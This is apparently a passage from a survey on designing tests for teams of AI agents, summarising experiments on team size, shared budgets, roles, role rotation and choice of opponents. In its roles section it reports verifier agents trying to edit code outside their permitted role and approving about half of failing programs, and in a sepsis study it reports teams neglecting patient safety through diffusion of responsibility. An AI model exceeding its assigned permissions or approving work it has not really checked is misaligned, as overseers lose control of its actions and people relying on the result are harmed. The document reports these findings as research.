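| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

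These are average solve rates over 25 games, and the team's advantage grew with its size. But teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at all, and two of those account for almost nine tenths of their lead over independent agents. Sonnet 4.6 was also weak at this benchmark, which newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now handle easily.

In the main experiment every agent had the full allowance of actions, so five agents had five times as many as one. Park and colleagues then varied the allowance in two games that had benefited from communication. A single agent with five times the normal allowance still did far worse than the team. But when five agents shared one agent's allowance, they got no further than the first level in one game and the third in the other, and a single agent with the same total beat them. Even with full allowances, the independent agents were ahead of the teams until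 each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. Teams need some time to organise themselves, so they may do worse in tests with a small budget and better in tests with a large one.

Time can also be the limit. In *COOP²*, Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) set teams of three and six agents to collect materials and make tools in a survival game, where the best materials require good tools and several agents acting together. A game ended when the agents ran out of steps or real time. The agents worked without messages, under a leader, or after a discussion in which they spoke in turn. The table gives the average scores for three agents and then for six.

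| Model | No messages | With a leader | Speaking in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 809 → 691 | 267 → 230 | 182 → 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 147 → 87 | 39 → 142 | 29 → 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 30 → 33 | 24 → 51 | 18 → 20 |

Yang and colleagues say the score dropped from 809 to 691 because agents competed for the same materials. That is possible, but they ran each setting only five times, and scores in single games were typically 300 to 400 points above or below the average, so a difference of 118 could easily be due to chance.

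The fall from 182 to 35 is much too large for that. When six agents spoke in order, the game waited for all of them, and the team completed only 21 steps on average, compared with 54 for three agents. The lost steps were also the most valuable, because a team spends its early steps making the tools it needs to get the best materials. Limiting only the number of steps would show whether six agents also make worse plans. A different model, Llama-4-Scout, clearly gained from the same doubling when the team had a leader.

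### Separate agents for separate users

The agents in both of these experiments shared a score. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios and released 74 as a benchmark called MAMUBench, leaving out the three with the merge queue.

| Shared resource | Agents | Scenarios | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget for computing jobs | 4, 8 or 16 | 25 | Value of the finished jobs |
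| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | 17 to 52 | 24 | Urgent patients seen in time, and displaced patients rebooked |
| Group order or booking | 4, 8 or 16 | 25 | Whether one user's specific request is met |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 4 | 3 | Value of the merged changes |

They compared four formations:

- solo, in which one agent works for one user and nobody else needs the resource;
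- a coordinator, in which one agent serves all the users;
- a silent group, in which each user has an agent but the agents cannot message each other;
- a group with messages.

Paliskara and colleagues use "team" for both kinds of group. But no rule rewards the agents jointly, so each agent is closer to a team of one, and going from 4 to 16 users increases the number of teams rather than their size. The group is still scored as a whole, so its score can fall even when every agent serves its own user loyally.

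In one of the budget scenarios, for example, four users have 92 computing jobs that would take 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. One user needs 40 jobs for an executive review on Monday, another wants ten runs for a paper, a third has 40 routine checks, and the fourth has a two-stage job that can wait until Friday. All the jobs start on their own. At the planned speed they use 320,000 tokens a minute, so the budget runs out after a little over five hours. By then 90 of the jobs, which take 15 hours each, are about a third done.

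Doing nothing is therefore disastrous, and someone has to stop jobs early. One reasonable plan would keep the 40 jobs for the review (72 million tokens) and the first five runs for the paper (27 million), and cancel the rest. Any agent can cancel any job, but this plan would leave two of the users with nothing, and their agents would have to accept that.

The table shows the average value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result.

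| Model | Coordinator | Group with messages | Silent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Messages helped a great deal, but even with them neither model reached half of its coordinator's result.

Many agents in the larger groups never acted. When group size increased from 4 to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents stayed at three or four with GPT-5.6-sol, but with Sonnet 5 it fell from between two and three to between one and two.

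The evidence that size caused this is weaker than it appears, because the groups of 4, 8 and 16 worked on different scenarios with different jobs and budgets. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger groups scored lower when fewer agents took part, when they started late and when they spent more on jobs that never finished. Harder scenarios for 16 users could also produce all of these patterns. The coordinator is a partial control because it faced the same jobs, and it clearly beat the groups in the scenarios with 8 and 16 users.

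A cleaner test would change only the number of agents and keep the same 16 lists of jobs and the same budget. One agent could handle all 16 lists, then four agents could handle four each, eight could handle two each, and 16 could handle one each. Such a test would use many tokens, because a single run of the 74 scenarios of MAMUBench, with Opus 5 in a group with messages, already takes 3.4 billion.

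### What a lead changed

Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it just gave advice. Groups with a lead did better than groups without one in every version and at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible result. This fits the idea that no agent had taken responsibility for the whole budget. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of 4 and 8 beat the coordinator.

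But the comparison with the coordinator isn't fair, because the leads had different instructions. Every lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, and to settle on a plan within 15 minutes. The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the leads' instructions might have done just as well.

The merge queue supports this suspicion. Four users each wanted a fix merged before a release, but there was not enough time for all four. Groups achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. With a lead, a stated order of priority and an early decision to drop the last fix, both models reached 97%. The groups had mainly lacked a shared order of priority. Once they knew the order, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, though Sonnet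 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last fix.

For group orders and bookings, having a lead made little difference. The coordinator met the user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the group did. Someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of the group's completed orders, but the message reached that agent's context before it paid in only 47% to 67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed games with Opus 5, the group met the request in 45.5% of plain reruns and in 47.4% of those where only a lead could pay. A software change that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%, fixing much of what had looked like poor teamwork.

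### When silence worked as well

In the clinic, to fit in an urgent patient, an agent must move a routine appointment and then rebook the patient who lost it. In half of the scenarios, each urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts are spread over two to five calls, some from other people such as relatives. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the agents booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one.

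| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: group with messages | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: group with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, separate agents did nearly as well as a coordinator when each agent had all the facts about its patient, and much worse when it didn't. Separate Opus 5 agents trailed an Opus 5 coordinator by a similar margin in both cases, so scattered information was not their main difficulty. They often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

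Silent groups matched or beat groups with messages for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent groups succeeded in 81.0% of cases, against 69.5% with messages. Agents in silent groups could all still read the patient notes and the calendar. For work like this, a shared record may be enough, and direct messages may only distract. The GPT-5.6-terra exception is doubtful because the software switched off agents that gave five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of that model's 120 silent games.

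Three added instructions raised the success rate of groups with messages from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The instructions told agents not to pass off urgent patients, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Both results are better than the coordinators' 84.3% and 74.2%, though the coordinators apparently did not receive the same instructions. These groups, with 17 to 52 agents, were the largest in the study, so a large group doesn't have to do badly.

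### Why more agents help in some tests and not in others

Single agents also did well in a comparison with ready-made workflows, which are fixed procedures for dividing a task among several copies of a model. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the BenchAgent framework to test a single agent and six workflows on ten sets of questions in mathematics, reading, coding and similar skills. The single agent answered 76.7% correctly. One workflow, EvoAgent, reached 79.7% with 1.27 times as many tokens, while the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower than the single agent. ChatEval, one of those five, scored 74.9% with more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

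These results compare complete workflows and can't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the six also differ in their roles, prompts and ways of combining answers. All ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of tasks that require searching for information and using tools. There the workflow Jarvis beat the single agent by 9 points after previously trailing it by 7, while EvoAgent fell slightly behind. Fu and colleagues ran GAIA only once, so the smaller differences there mean little.

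Whether agents can check each other's ideas may explain the disagreement with Park and colleagues. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent that clears a level has proof that its approach works, and the others can safely copy it. In one run of ChatEval on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one in 371 tasks and found that the discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and spoiled 36 right ones. Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where agents may not be able to tell which partial solution is better.

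The scores for coding and hard mathematics loosely fit this explanation. All six workflows beat the single agent on one set of programming problems, where an agent can run its code, and all six lost to it on competition mathematics. But AutoGen trailed the single agent by 24 points on another set of programming problems, so being able to run code was not enough to give a workflow the advantage. A direct test would let teams play ARC-AGI-3 without telling them until the end whether they had cleared a level. If checking matters, most of their advantage should disappear.

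Whether there is work to divide also matters. A single agent solved 94% of the school mathematics problems, which left little for others to add. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that one agent playing all the roles in turn matched or slightly beat separate agents, at lower cost. That is plausible when the agents are copies of one model with the same information. Searching a large body of software for security flaws is easier to split up. When Anthropic set 45 agents to this task with a shared forum, they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for independent agents. But the agents with the forum also used about four times as many tokens and searched more widely, and both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw in the parts that both had searched. Most of the gain may therefore have come from searching more places rather than from working together.

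The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which the effect of using several agents ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, depending on the task.

Large groups are at a disadvantage when their agents compete for a limited resource. Each agent in ARC-AGI-3 had its own allowance of actions, so adding a teammate didn't reduce what the others had. In the shared budget scenarios, all the agents drew on the same pool of tokens, and each new user added jobs that needed tokens. These agents also served different users, and the best result for one user could require another to get nothing.

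| Test | Common goal | Competition for a limited resource | Agents can check progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (Park and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Larger teams gained more |
| Survival game (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, for materials and time | Yes | Mixed, depending on the model and how agents talked |
| Shared budget (Paliskara and colleagues) | No | Yes | Partly | Coordinator did better |
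| BenchAgent (Fu and colleagues) | Yes | No | In some tasks | Single agent beat five of six workflows |

No one has varied these features within a single test, and the four tests also used different models. The effect of size can depend on the model. In Anthropic's fantasy game experiment, which used 10 to 80 agents, the share of proposed changes that the group accepted fell as the number of agents grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 and much less for newer models. The task and the time stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of size than the test with a shared budget. But the acceptance rate measures how smoothly the work went, not how good it was, and the finished games were all poor.

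### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In November 2026, the Chinese news outlet 快科技 reported in *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026) that a much larger group of 50 agents tried to build a civilization in Minecraft, failed, and became more bureaucratic than people. The startup investor Y Combinator published the original account, *Agents in Games* (2026), with Olam Labs, a company that builds environments for testing groups of agents.

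The 50 agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and had three hours to "Build a thriving civilization." Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree in reach. An agent called Ada became the leader, apparently because it was listed first in the directory. On the first night monsters killed many of the agents. Those who died lost only their equipment, but the agents spent the following nights huddled in shelters. They rationed food through a written queue, introduced permits and sent about 5,900 messages.

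It is unclear whether the size of the group is to blame. Fifty agents starting in one place soon run out of trees and food, but Y Combinator describes a single run with no smaller group for comparison, and 快科技 lists changing the group's size among the plans for later work. The other matches don't isolate the effect of size either, because the game changed along with the number of agents. Ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played ten copies of Claude Opus 5.5 in one game, and groups of 50 met in another. GPT won the larger contest by six matches to one, but if the sides were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of seven matches about one time in eight.

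In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, and they succeeded after 27 hours. The total working time was similar, at about 109 agent-hours compared with 150 for the group of 50. The four agents sent about 2 messages each per hour, and the 50 sent about 39. The four were also far less cautious, and carried on despite dying 605 times. The two experiments also differed in their models, run lengths and goals, and defeating a dragon has a clear end, unlike building a thriving civilization. The results therefore fit the view that small teams waste less effort, but don't establish it.

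Y Combinator has since started a colony of 25 agents. They run on GPT-6.1 Terra instead of Sol, so if they do better, the cause could be the smaller group, the different model or both. To test the effect of group size, Y Combinator would have to run Sol again with 25 agents, the same instruction, the same three hours and as much food and wood per agent as before.

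## Dividing roles, information and responsibility

After choosing the number of agents, a tester has to decide whether to give every member of a team the same role. Assigning different roles decides part of the division of work in advance. Roles can differ in five ways.

| What differs | Example | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Only the smith can forge a sword | Whether agents turn to the right partner and hand things over in time | The agent with the decisive skill may do nearly all the useful work |
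| Information | Only one cook knows the recipe, as in *Collab-Overcooked* | Whether agents pass on what others need | An agent that only follows clear orders looks like a good teammate |
| Authority | Only one agent can approve the result | Whether agents make good use of a power the others lack | One bad decision can ruin everyone's good work |
| Goals | One player secretly works against the group | Whether agents notice conflicting aims and deal with them | One side's goal may simply be easier to reach |
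| Workload | One coder has three modules to write and another has one | Whether agents help an overloaded teammate | The busiest agent makes the most mistakes and looks the weakest |

Unequal roles make a particular skill visible, but they also make it harder to judge each model from the team's score. One agent's skill may make up for another's weakness. For example, if the cook with the recipe gives perfect instructions, a weak partner may finish as many dishes as a strong one. A model can also seem better or worse than it is because its role was easy or hard.

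### Swapping the roles

The remedy is to swap the roles, as in Codenames. Full role rotation means running the same game with the models in every combination of roles. Suppose one agent leads and the other helps, and the four possible teams of models A and B get these average scores, which are invented for illustration:

| | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| **A leads** | 80 | 70 |
| **B leads** | 50 | 40 |

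Replacing A with B as leader lowers the team's result by 30 points, whether the helper is A (80 − 50) or B (70 − 40). Replacing A with B as helper lowers it by 10 points, whichever model leads. A is better in both roles, but the difference is three times as large in the leading role.

A test without rotation would give a different picture, depending on which teams the tester happened to run:

- If A always leads and only the helper changes, the scores are 80 and 70, and the models look almost equally good.
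- If A always helps and only the leader changes, the scores are 80 and 50. B looks far worse, and the tester never learns that it is a decent helper.
- If each model plays only with its own copy, the scores are 80 and 40. The gap of 40 points is the sum of the two role gaps, but nothing in the scores shows how to split it.
- If A and B play together only with B in the lead, the team scores 50, and A may get part of the blame for B's leadership.

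The tester should also check for an interaction, meaning that the gap between A and B in one role depends on which model fills the other. Here there is none, because (80 − 70) − (50 − 40) = 0. If two copies of B had scored 65 instead of 40, the result would be (80 − 70) − (50 − 65) = 25. B would then be a worse helper than A when A leads but a better one when B leads, perhaps because copies of B interpret instructions the same way. In that case, no single number describes how well B helps, and the tester should report all four scores.

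Interactions take many games to detect. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 3 points, the gap in the leading role, averaged over both helpers, also has a standard error of 3 points. The interaction has a standard error of 6 points, so measuring it as precisely as the gap takes four times as many games.

### Swaps with real models

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, ran grids of this kind with a planner, which breaks a task into steps, and an executor, which carries them out with tools. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial documents, a small and a larger version of the model Qwen3.5 got these percentages right:

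| | Small model executes | Large model executes |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model plans** | 28.7 | 60.0 |
| **Large model plans** | 20.0 | 57.3 |

Using the large model as executor raised accuracy by 31.3 or 37.3 points (34.3 on average). Using it as planner lowered accuracy by 8.7 or 2.7 points (5.7 on average). A tester who compared the models only as planners would conclude that the larger one was worse.

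The pattern was the opposite on MedAgentBench, where agents work with patients' records. A larger planner added 29.0 points there, and a larger executor added only 3.0. Which role matters most therefore depends on the kind of task, so a tester who changes the task has to rotate the roles again.

Direction also mattered in a test of software repairs. Jiang and colleagues compared each mixed team with a blend of the two single-model teams that would cost the same. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 beat the blend by 44 points, while MiniMax planning for GPT-5.4 fell 8.1 points short. (Their introduction gives the loss from reversing the pair as 36 points, but that figure belongs to two other models.)

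Full rotation requires many more runs as roles are added. With three models and three roles, there are already 27 possible teams. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, ran all 27 on 25 tasks, three times each. The best team passed 20 of its 75 runs and the worst passed 8. But the ranking of the teams changed greatly between repetitions, with correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order each time. Kim and colleagues sensibly relied instead on each model's average result in each role. Each average covers the nine teams with that model in that role, for a total of 675 runs.

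A tester who can't run all 27 teams can run three, with the models in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each model fills each role once. This design can't reveal interactions, and large ones will distort the comparison of the models.

### When an agent does someone else's job

Rotation works only if agents stay in their roles, and a prompt may not be enough to keep them there. Kim and colleagues therefore enforced three roles with file permissions. The planner reads the full requirements but can't change the program. The executor changes the program but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements and the program, and approves or rejects the result.

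For comparison, other teams had the same roles set only in their prompts. The pass rates were almost the same, at 40.5% with enforced permissions and 42.7% without. But verifiers tried to edit the program 256 times when the restriction was only in the prompt, compared with 72 times when permissions enforced it. The pass rate alone doesn't show how often verifiers tried to do the executor's work, so a tester should also count attempts to act outside a role.

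The verifiers also judged programs poorly. Across the 27 kinds of team, they approved 49% of the failing programs they ruled on. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. An agent with the power to approve work can therefore make a team worse, even if its teammates work well.

Role duties can also distort a comparison with a single agent. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses published runs from this benchmark in which the full team passed 35.4% of the time and a single agent with all the information passed 15.9%. Most of that gap arose because single agents often failed to write a sign-off file, which is the verifier's job in a team. When a missing sign-off no longer counted as a failure, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

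### Teams of specialists

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams whose roles differ mainly in ability. Teams of 3 to 20 agents explore, fight, gather and craft in an online role-playing game. Each agent has its own skills, equipment and starting place, and the agents can coordinate only by chat.

In one of the simplest tasks, three agents have to make a magic staff. A lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns each log into four sticks, and a wizard combines five sticks with a bead, so the lumberjack has to deliver two logs. In a larger task, eight agents in three regions gather wood and metal and bring them to a crafter, who makes a pickaxe.

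Each action covers a whole activity, such as walking to a tree and cutting it down, so that teams don't fail because of clumsy movement. A program checks at the end whether the team reached its goal. The benchmark has 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants, most of them harder, written by a language model.

| Model in every role | Original tasks solved | Variants solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 24% |
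| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 10% |

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Because every agent in a team ran on the same model, the results also don't show whether Gemini was better at leading, crafting or fighting. A follow-up study could test this by rotating the roles among different models.

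Shu and colleagues designed the tasks so that no member of the team has everything needed to finish alone. When they gave all the roles and items to a single Gemini agent, it solved 28.6% of tasks, well below the team's 52%. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The single agent's rate is exactly 10 out of 35, which suggests that it played only the 35-task subset used for other experiments, on which the team solved 54.3%. It may also have had fewer actions, since a team of three takes three actions per round.

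Shu and colleagues sorted 61 errors in Gemini's messages by type. Most often (23 cases), an agent repeated old news or asked about finished work. In 10 cases, an agent gave the wrong role for itself or asked the wrong teammate for supplies. Another 9 messages contained false information, such as the wrong item name, and 7 declared the task finished too early. Agents therefore confused roles less often than they lost track of what teammates had already done.

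There is only weak evidence that unequal roles make the test more informative. When Shu and colleagues removed the information about different roles, the number of successful tasks fell from 19 (54.3%) to 16 (45.7%). A difference of three tasks could be due to chance, and it doesn't show which roles helped.

The test uses 3 to 20 agents, but 45 of its 100 original tasks use only three. It has no rival teams, so agents never have to hide a plan or protect a specialist from opponents. As part of the scoring, Shu and colleagues also measure how much each action contributed to the result.

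### Identical agents that get in each other's way

Giving every agent the same role avoids these complications, but two copies of a model that see the same situation tend to make the same choice, even when they need to make different ones. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with a small game called DivvyBench.

Yuan and colleagues describe a game in which two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. The agents choose at the same time and can't send messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if both do. The game tests coordination rather than rivalry, because both agents want to collect all eight targets, although Yuan and colleagues call the ones that only one agent should pick "competitive".

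If both agents reach for the red ball when only one should, neither gets it. Both then decide to switch, and both reach for the blue one. Naming one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" doesn't indicate which ball each should take, and it didn't help by itself. With ordinary reasoning and no randomness in the models' answers, the agents never finished a game of this kind, with or without the names.

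Yuan and colleagues then added instructions telling the agents to work out from the scene whether to divide the targets or meet at them, and to use their role names to decide who takes which. Every agent was named either Leader or Follower. The table shows the percentage of games the agents finished when their answers included some randomness.

| Instructions | Targets for one agent | Targets for both agents | Both kinds together |
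|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Predict what the partner will do | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Divide the work from the scene and the role | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The new instructions did little unless the agents had different names. Without randomness, agents that had the instructions but identical descriptions finished only 0.7% of the games in which they had to separate. They finished 92.7% when labelled A0 and A1, and all of them when labelled Leader and Follower. Names without the instructions also achieved almost nothing. Because the instructions included a rule for dividing targets in a fixed order, the experiment shows that agents can apply such a rule, but not that they would invent one.

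The task with one-agent targets is easy, so the agents' low scores on it reflect how alike their choices were. Suppose two simple programs each pick one of the remaining targets at random. They choose different ones with probability 7/8 when eight remain, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the number falls to six, four and two. The chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is the product of these, about 27%. In the ten steps the agents are allowed, the programs would finish about 98% of the time. They would almost never finish if both had to pick the same target, so a test needs both kinds of target.

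Small differences in what the agents see also matter. When Yuan and colleagues shuffled the list of targets for one agent, agents using ordinary reasoning finished 92.0% of the games with one-agent targets, up from 40.7%, but only 0.7% of those with two-agent targets, down from 96.7%. Each agent was apparently picking from near the top of its own list. A tester who lists the same objects in a different order for each agent therefore gives the agents unequal information, perhaps without intending to.

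### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Even when each agent knows its own role, some problems may fall outside everyone's role. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. A project manager split the task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another. The comparison covered five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

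The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. No program can both catch 27 of those cases and stay within a budget of $1,000 per patient. That budget pays for 14 treatments, enough for half the cases at best, and catching 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how to weigh them.

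Teams mostly gave safety less weight than single agents did. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team. In one, a coder became the safety lead, who was responsible for the complete program and could change anyone's part of it. In another, the manager wrote a safety requirements document before dividing the work. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the plain team's share of sepsis cases caught.

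| Model | Single agent | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

The gap between single agents and plain teams was large for three models and close to zero for the other two. Using the lead and the document together narrowed the gap most reliably. Adding reviewers didn't reliably close it, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

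A program that treated everyone would catch every case, so a higher number here reflects a different choice, not a better program. The improved teams also had special instructions about safety that the single agents lacked. To account for this, Srinivasan and colleagues ran single agents that were told they were responsible for the system's safety. The teams with both changes did about as well as these agents.

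They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. To test this, they had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent ran the complete program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for plain teams. Statistically adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. They also account for 76% of the benefit of a safety lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the document. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

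This is good evidence that teams did worse when nobody checked the whole program, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. The researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them, so something else may have produced both the checks and the safer programs. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's score, which may have affected its marks, although it had to support every mark with a quotation. Lack of contact may also have contributed. A group chat added 54 points for Mythos Preview without putting anyone in charge of safety, though it made no difference for Opus 4.6.

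The results were weaker in a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles and should avoid misinformation. Single agents scored 12.4 points higher on safety than plain teams. The lead and the document together recovered 8.5 of those points, but the lead alone recovered only 1.5, which could be chance. The same three behaviours explained 16% of the gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest here, at about 3 points. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's teams will be safe on one task because they were safe on another.

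Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above those of a single agent. For most of the other models, the gap between team and single-agent scores was smaller to begin with.

A tester can look for this kind of failure by including an outcome that depends on every agent's part and comparing versions in which nobody, everybody or one named agent is responsible for it. The named agent also needs the power to act, as the safety lead had over the others' code. Groups also did better with a lead in the experiments with a shared token budget. All the agents in each of these safety teams ran on the same model, so it is unclear whether the lead has to be the strongest member. A tester could find out by rotating a strong and a weak model between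 the lead's role and the coders' roles.

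## Choosing teammates and opponents, and how many games to play

A tested model's score can depend as much on the players in the other seats as on its own play. A tester has four main options for filling those seats.

| Who fills the other seats | What the score means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the tested model (self-play) | How well the model works with itself, or competes against itself | Copies may agree only because they think alike |
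| A fixed reference model | How well the model does with or against that one player | A weak reference does not punish mistakes |
| All combinations of the models (cross-play) | How well the model does on average in this particular field | The average changes with the field and can hide a bad pairing |
| A hidden set of unfamiliar players | How well the model copes with strangers | The set may be small, or unlike the strangers the model will meet later |

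### Copies that think alike

Self-play is the simplest option because it needs only one model. Its main weakness shows in a small game that Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave to pairs of models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns the pair 0.5 points.

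Two players who have agreed that "light on" means "cat" earn 10 every time. Players who have agreed on nothing should remove the wall and take a safe 5, because guessing what the light means earns (10 − 10)/2 = 0 on average. Suppose three models have different habits, and each pair plays in both roles:

| Model | Habit | Score with its own copy | Average score with the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
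| A | Light on means cat | 10 | −3.6 |
| B | Light on means dog | 10 | −3.6 |
| C | Removes the wall, and never guesses from the light | 5 | 2.75 |

A and B always misread each other and lose 10. A pair that includes C earns 5 when C plays Alice and 0.5 when C plays Bob, an average of 2.75. C ranks last in self-play but first in cross-play.

Real models behaved much like A and B. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, so it did well with its own copy. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning but signalled anyway, and GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points, although Hayler and colleagues had told them to aim for a high score in cross-play. Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

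Copies don't always agree either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its signal carried no information. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that knowing they shared an identity helped copies when they had to make the same choice and hurt them when they had to make different ones. Results for pairs of copies also did not predict results for teams.

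Self-play has another limitation in competitive games. The average win rate is fixed, so the score compares the model's skill in one role with its skill in another. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, ran ten models through 22 games, including Werewolves, in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the villagers. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini villagers, because the model was also very good in that role.

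### A fixed reference

A reference model gives every tested model the same teammates or opponents, and it lets a tester add a new model later without rerunning the old ones. Earlier benchmarks often worked this way. According to He and colleagues, AvalonBench used scripted programs as opponents, MAgIC used GPT-4 and LLMArena used GPT-3.5.

The reference opponent has to be good enough to exploit mistakes, and Yi-1.5-9B in BattleAgentBench was not. Suppose model A leaves its base unguarded in 30% of games and model B does so in 5%. Against a strong opponent that always exploits the mistake, A loses 30% of its games this way and B loses 5%. Against a weak opponent that exploits only one chance in ten, A loses 3% and B loses 0.5%, so the two models look almost equal. A reference opponent that beats every tested model also hides their differences, because they all score close to zero.

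A player that chooses at random is a useful second reference because it shows how much of a score requires skill. He and colleagues added one to their tournament. In the hidden-role games, the median model rated 205 Elo points above it, equivalent to winning about 76% of the time. In simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, the lead was only 10 points, or about 51%, partly because no strategy can beat random play by much in such games. In games where everyone plays alone, He and colleagues gave the random player only one seat. With random players in all the other seats, the tested model would have had nobody to bargain with.

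Testing a model with several reference agents is safer than using one, since it may happen to suit or exploit a single partner. *MINDGAMES* released a frozen pool of highly ranked entries that rarely made invalid moves. Avoiding invalid moves mattered because about half of the final-stage games of Secret Mafia, a six-player game, contained an error, and the ranking partly rewarded agents for surviving while others made mistakes. But developers can now practise against the published pool, so a good result against it may not carry over to unfamiliar agents.

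### Mixing the models

Cross-play scores depend on which agents take part rather than on one reference. If a tester adds three weak models to a tournament, the other models' win rates rise. Ratings such as Elo are meant to correct for this by accounting for each opponent's strength.

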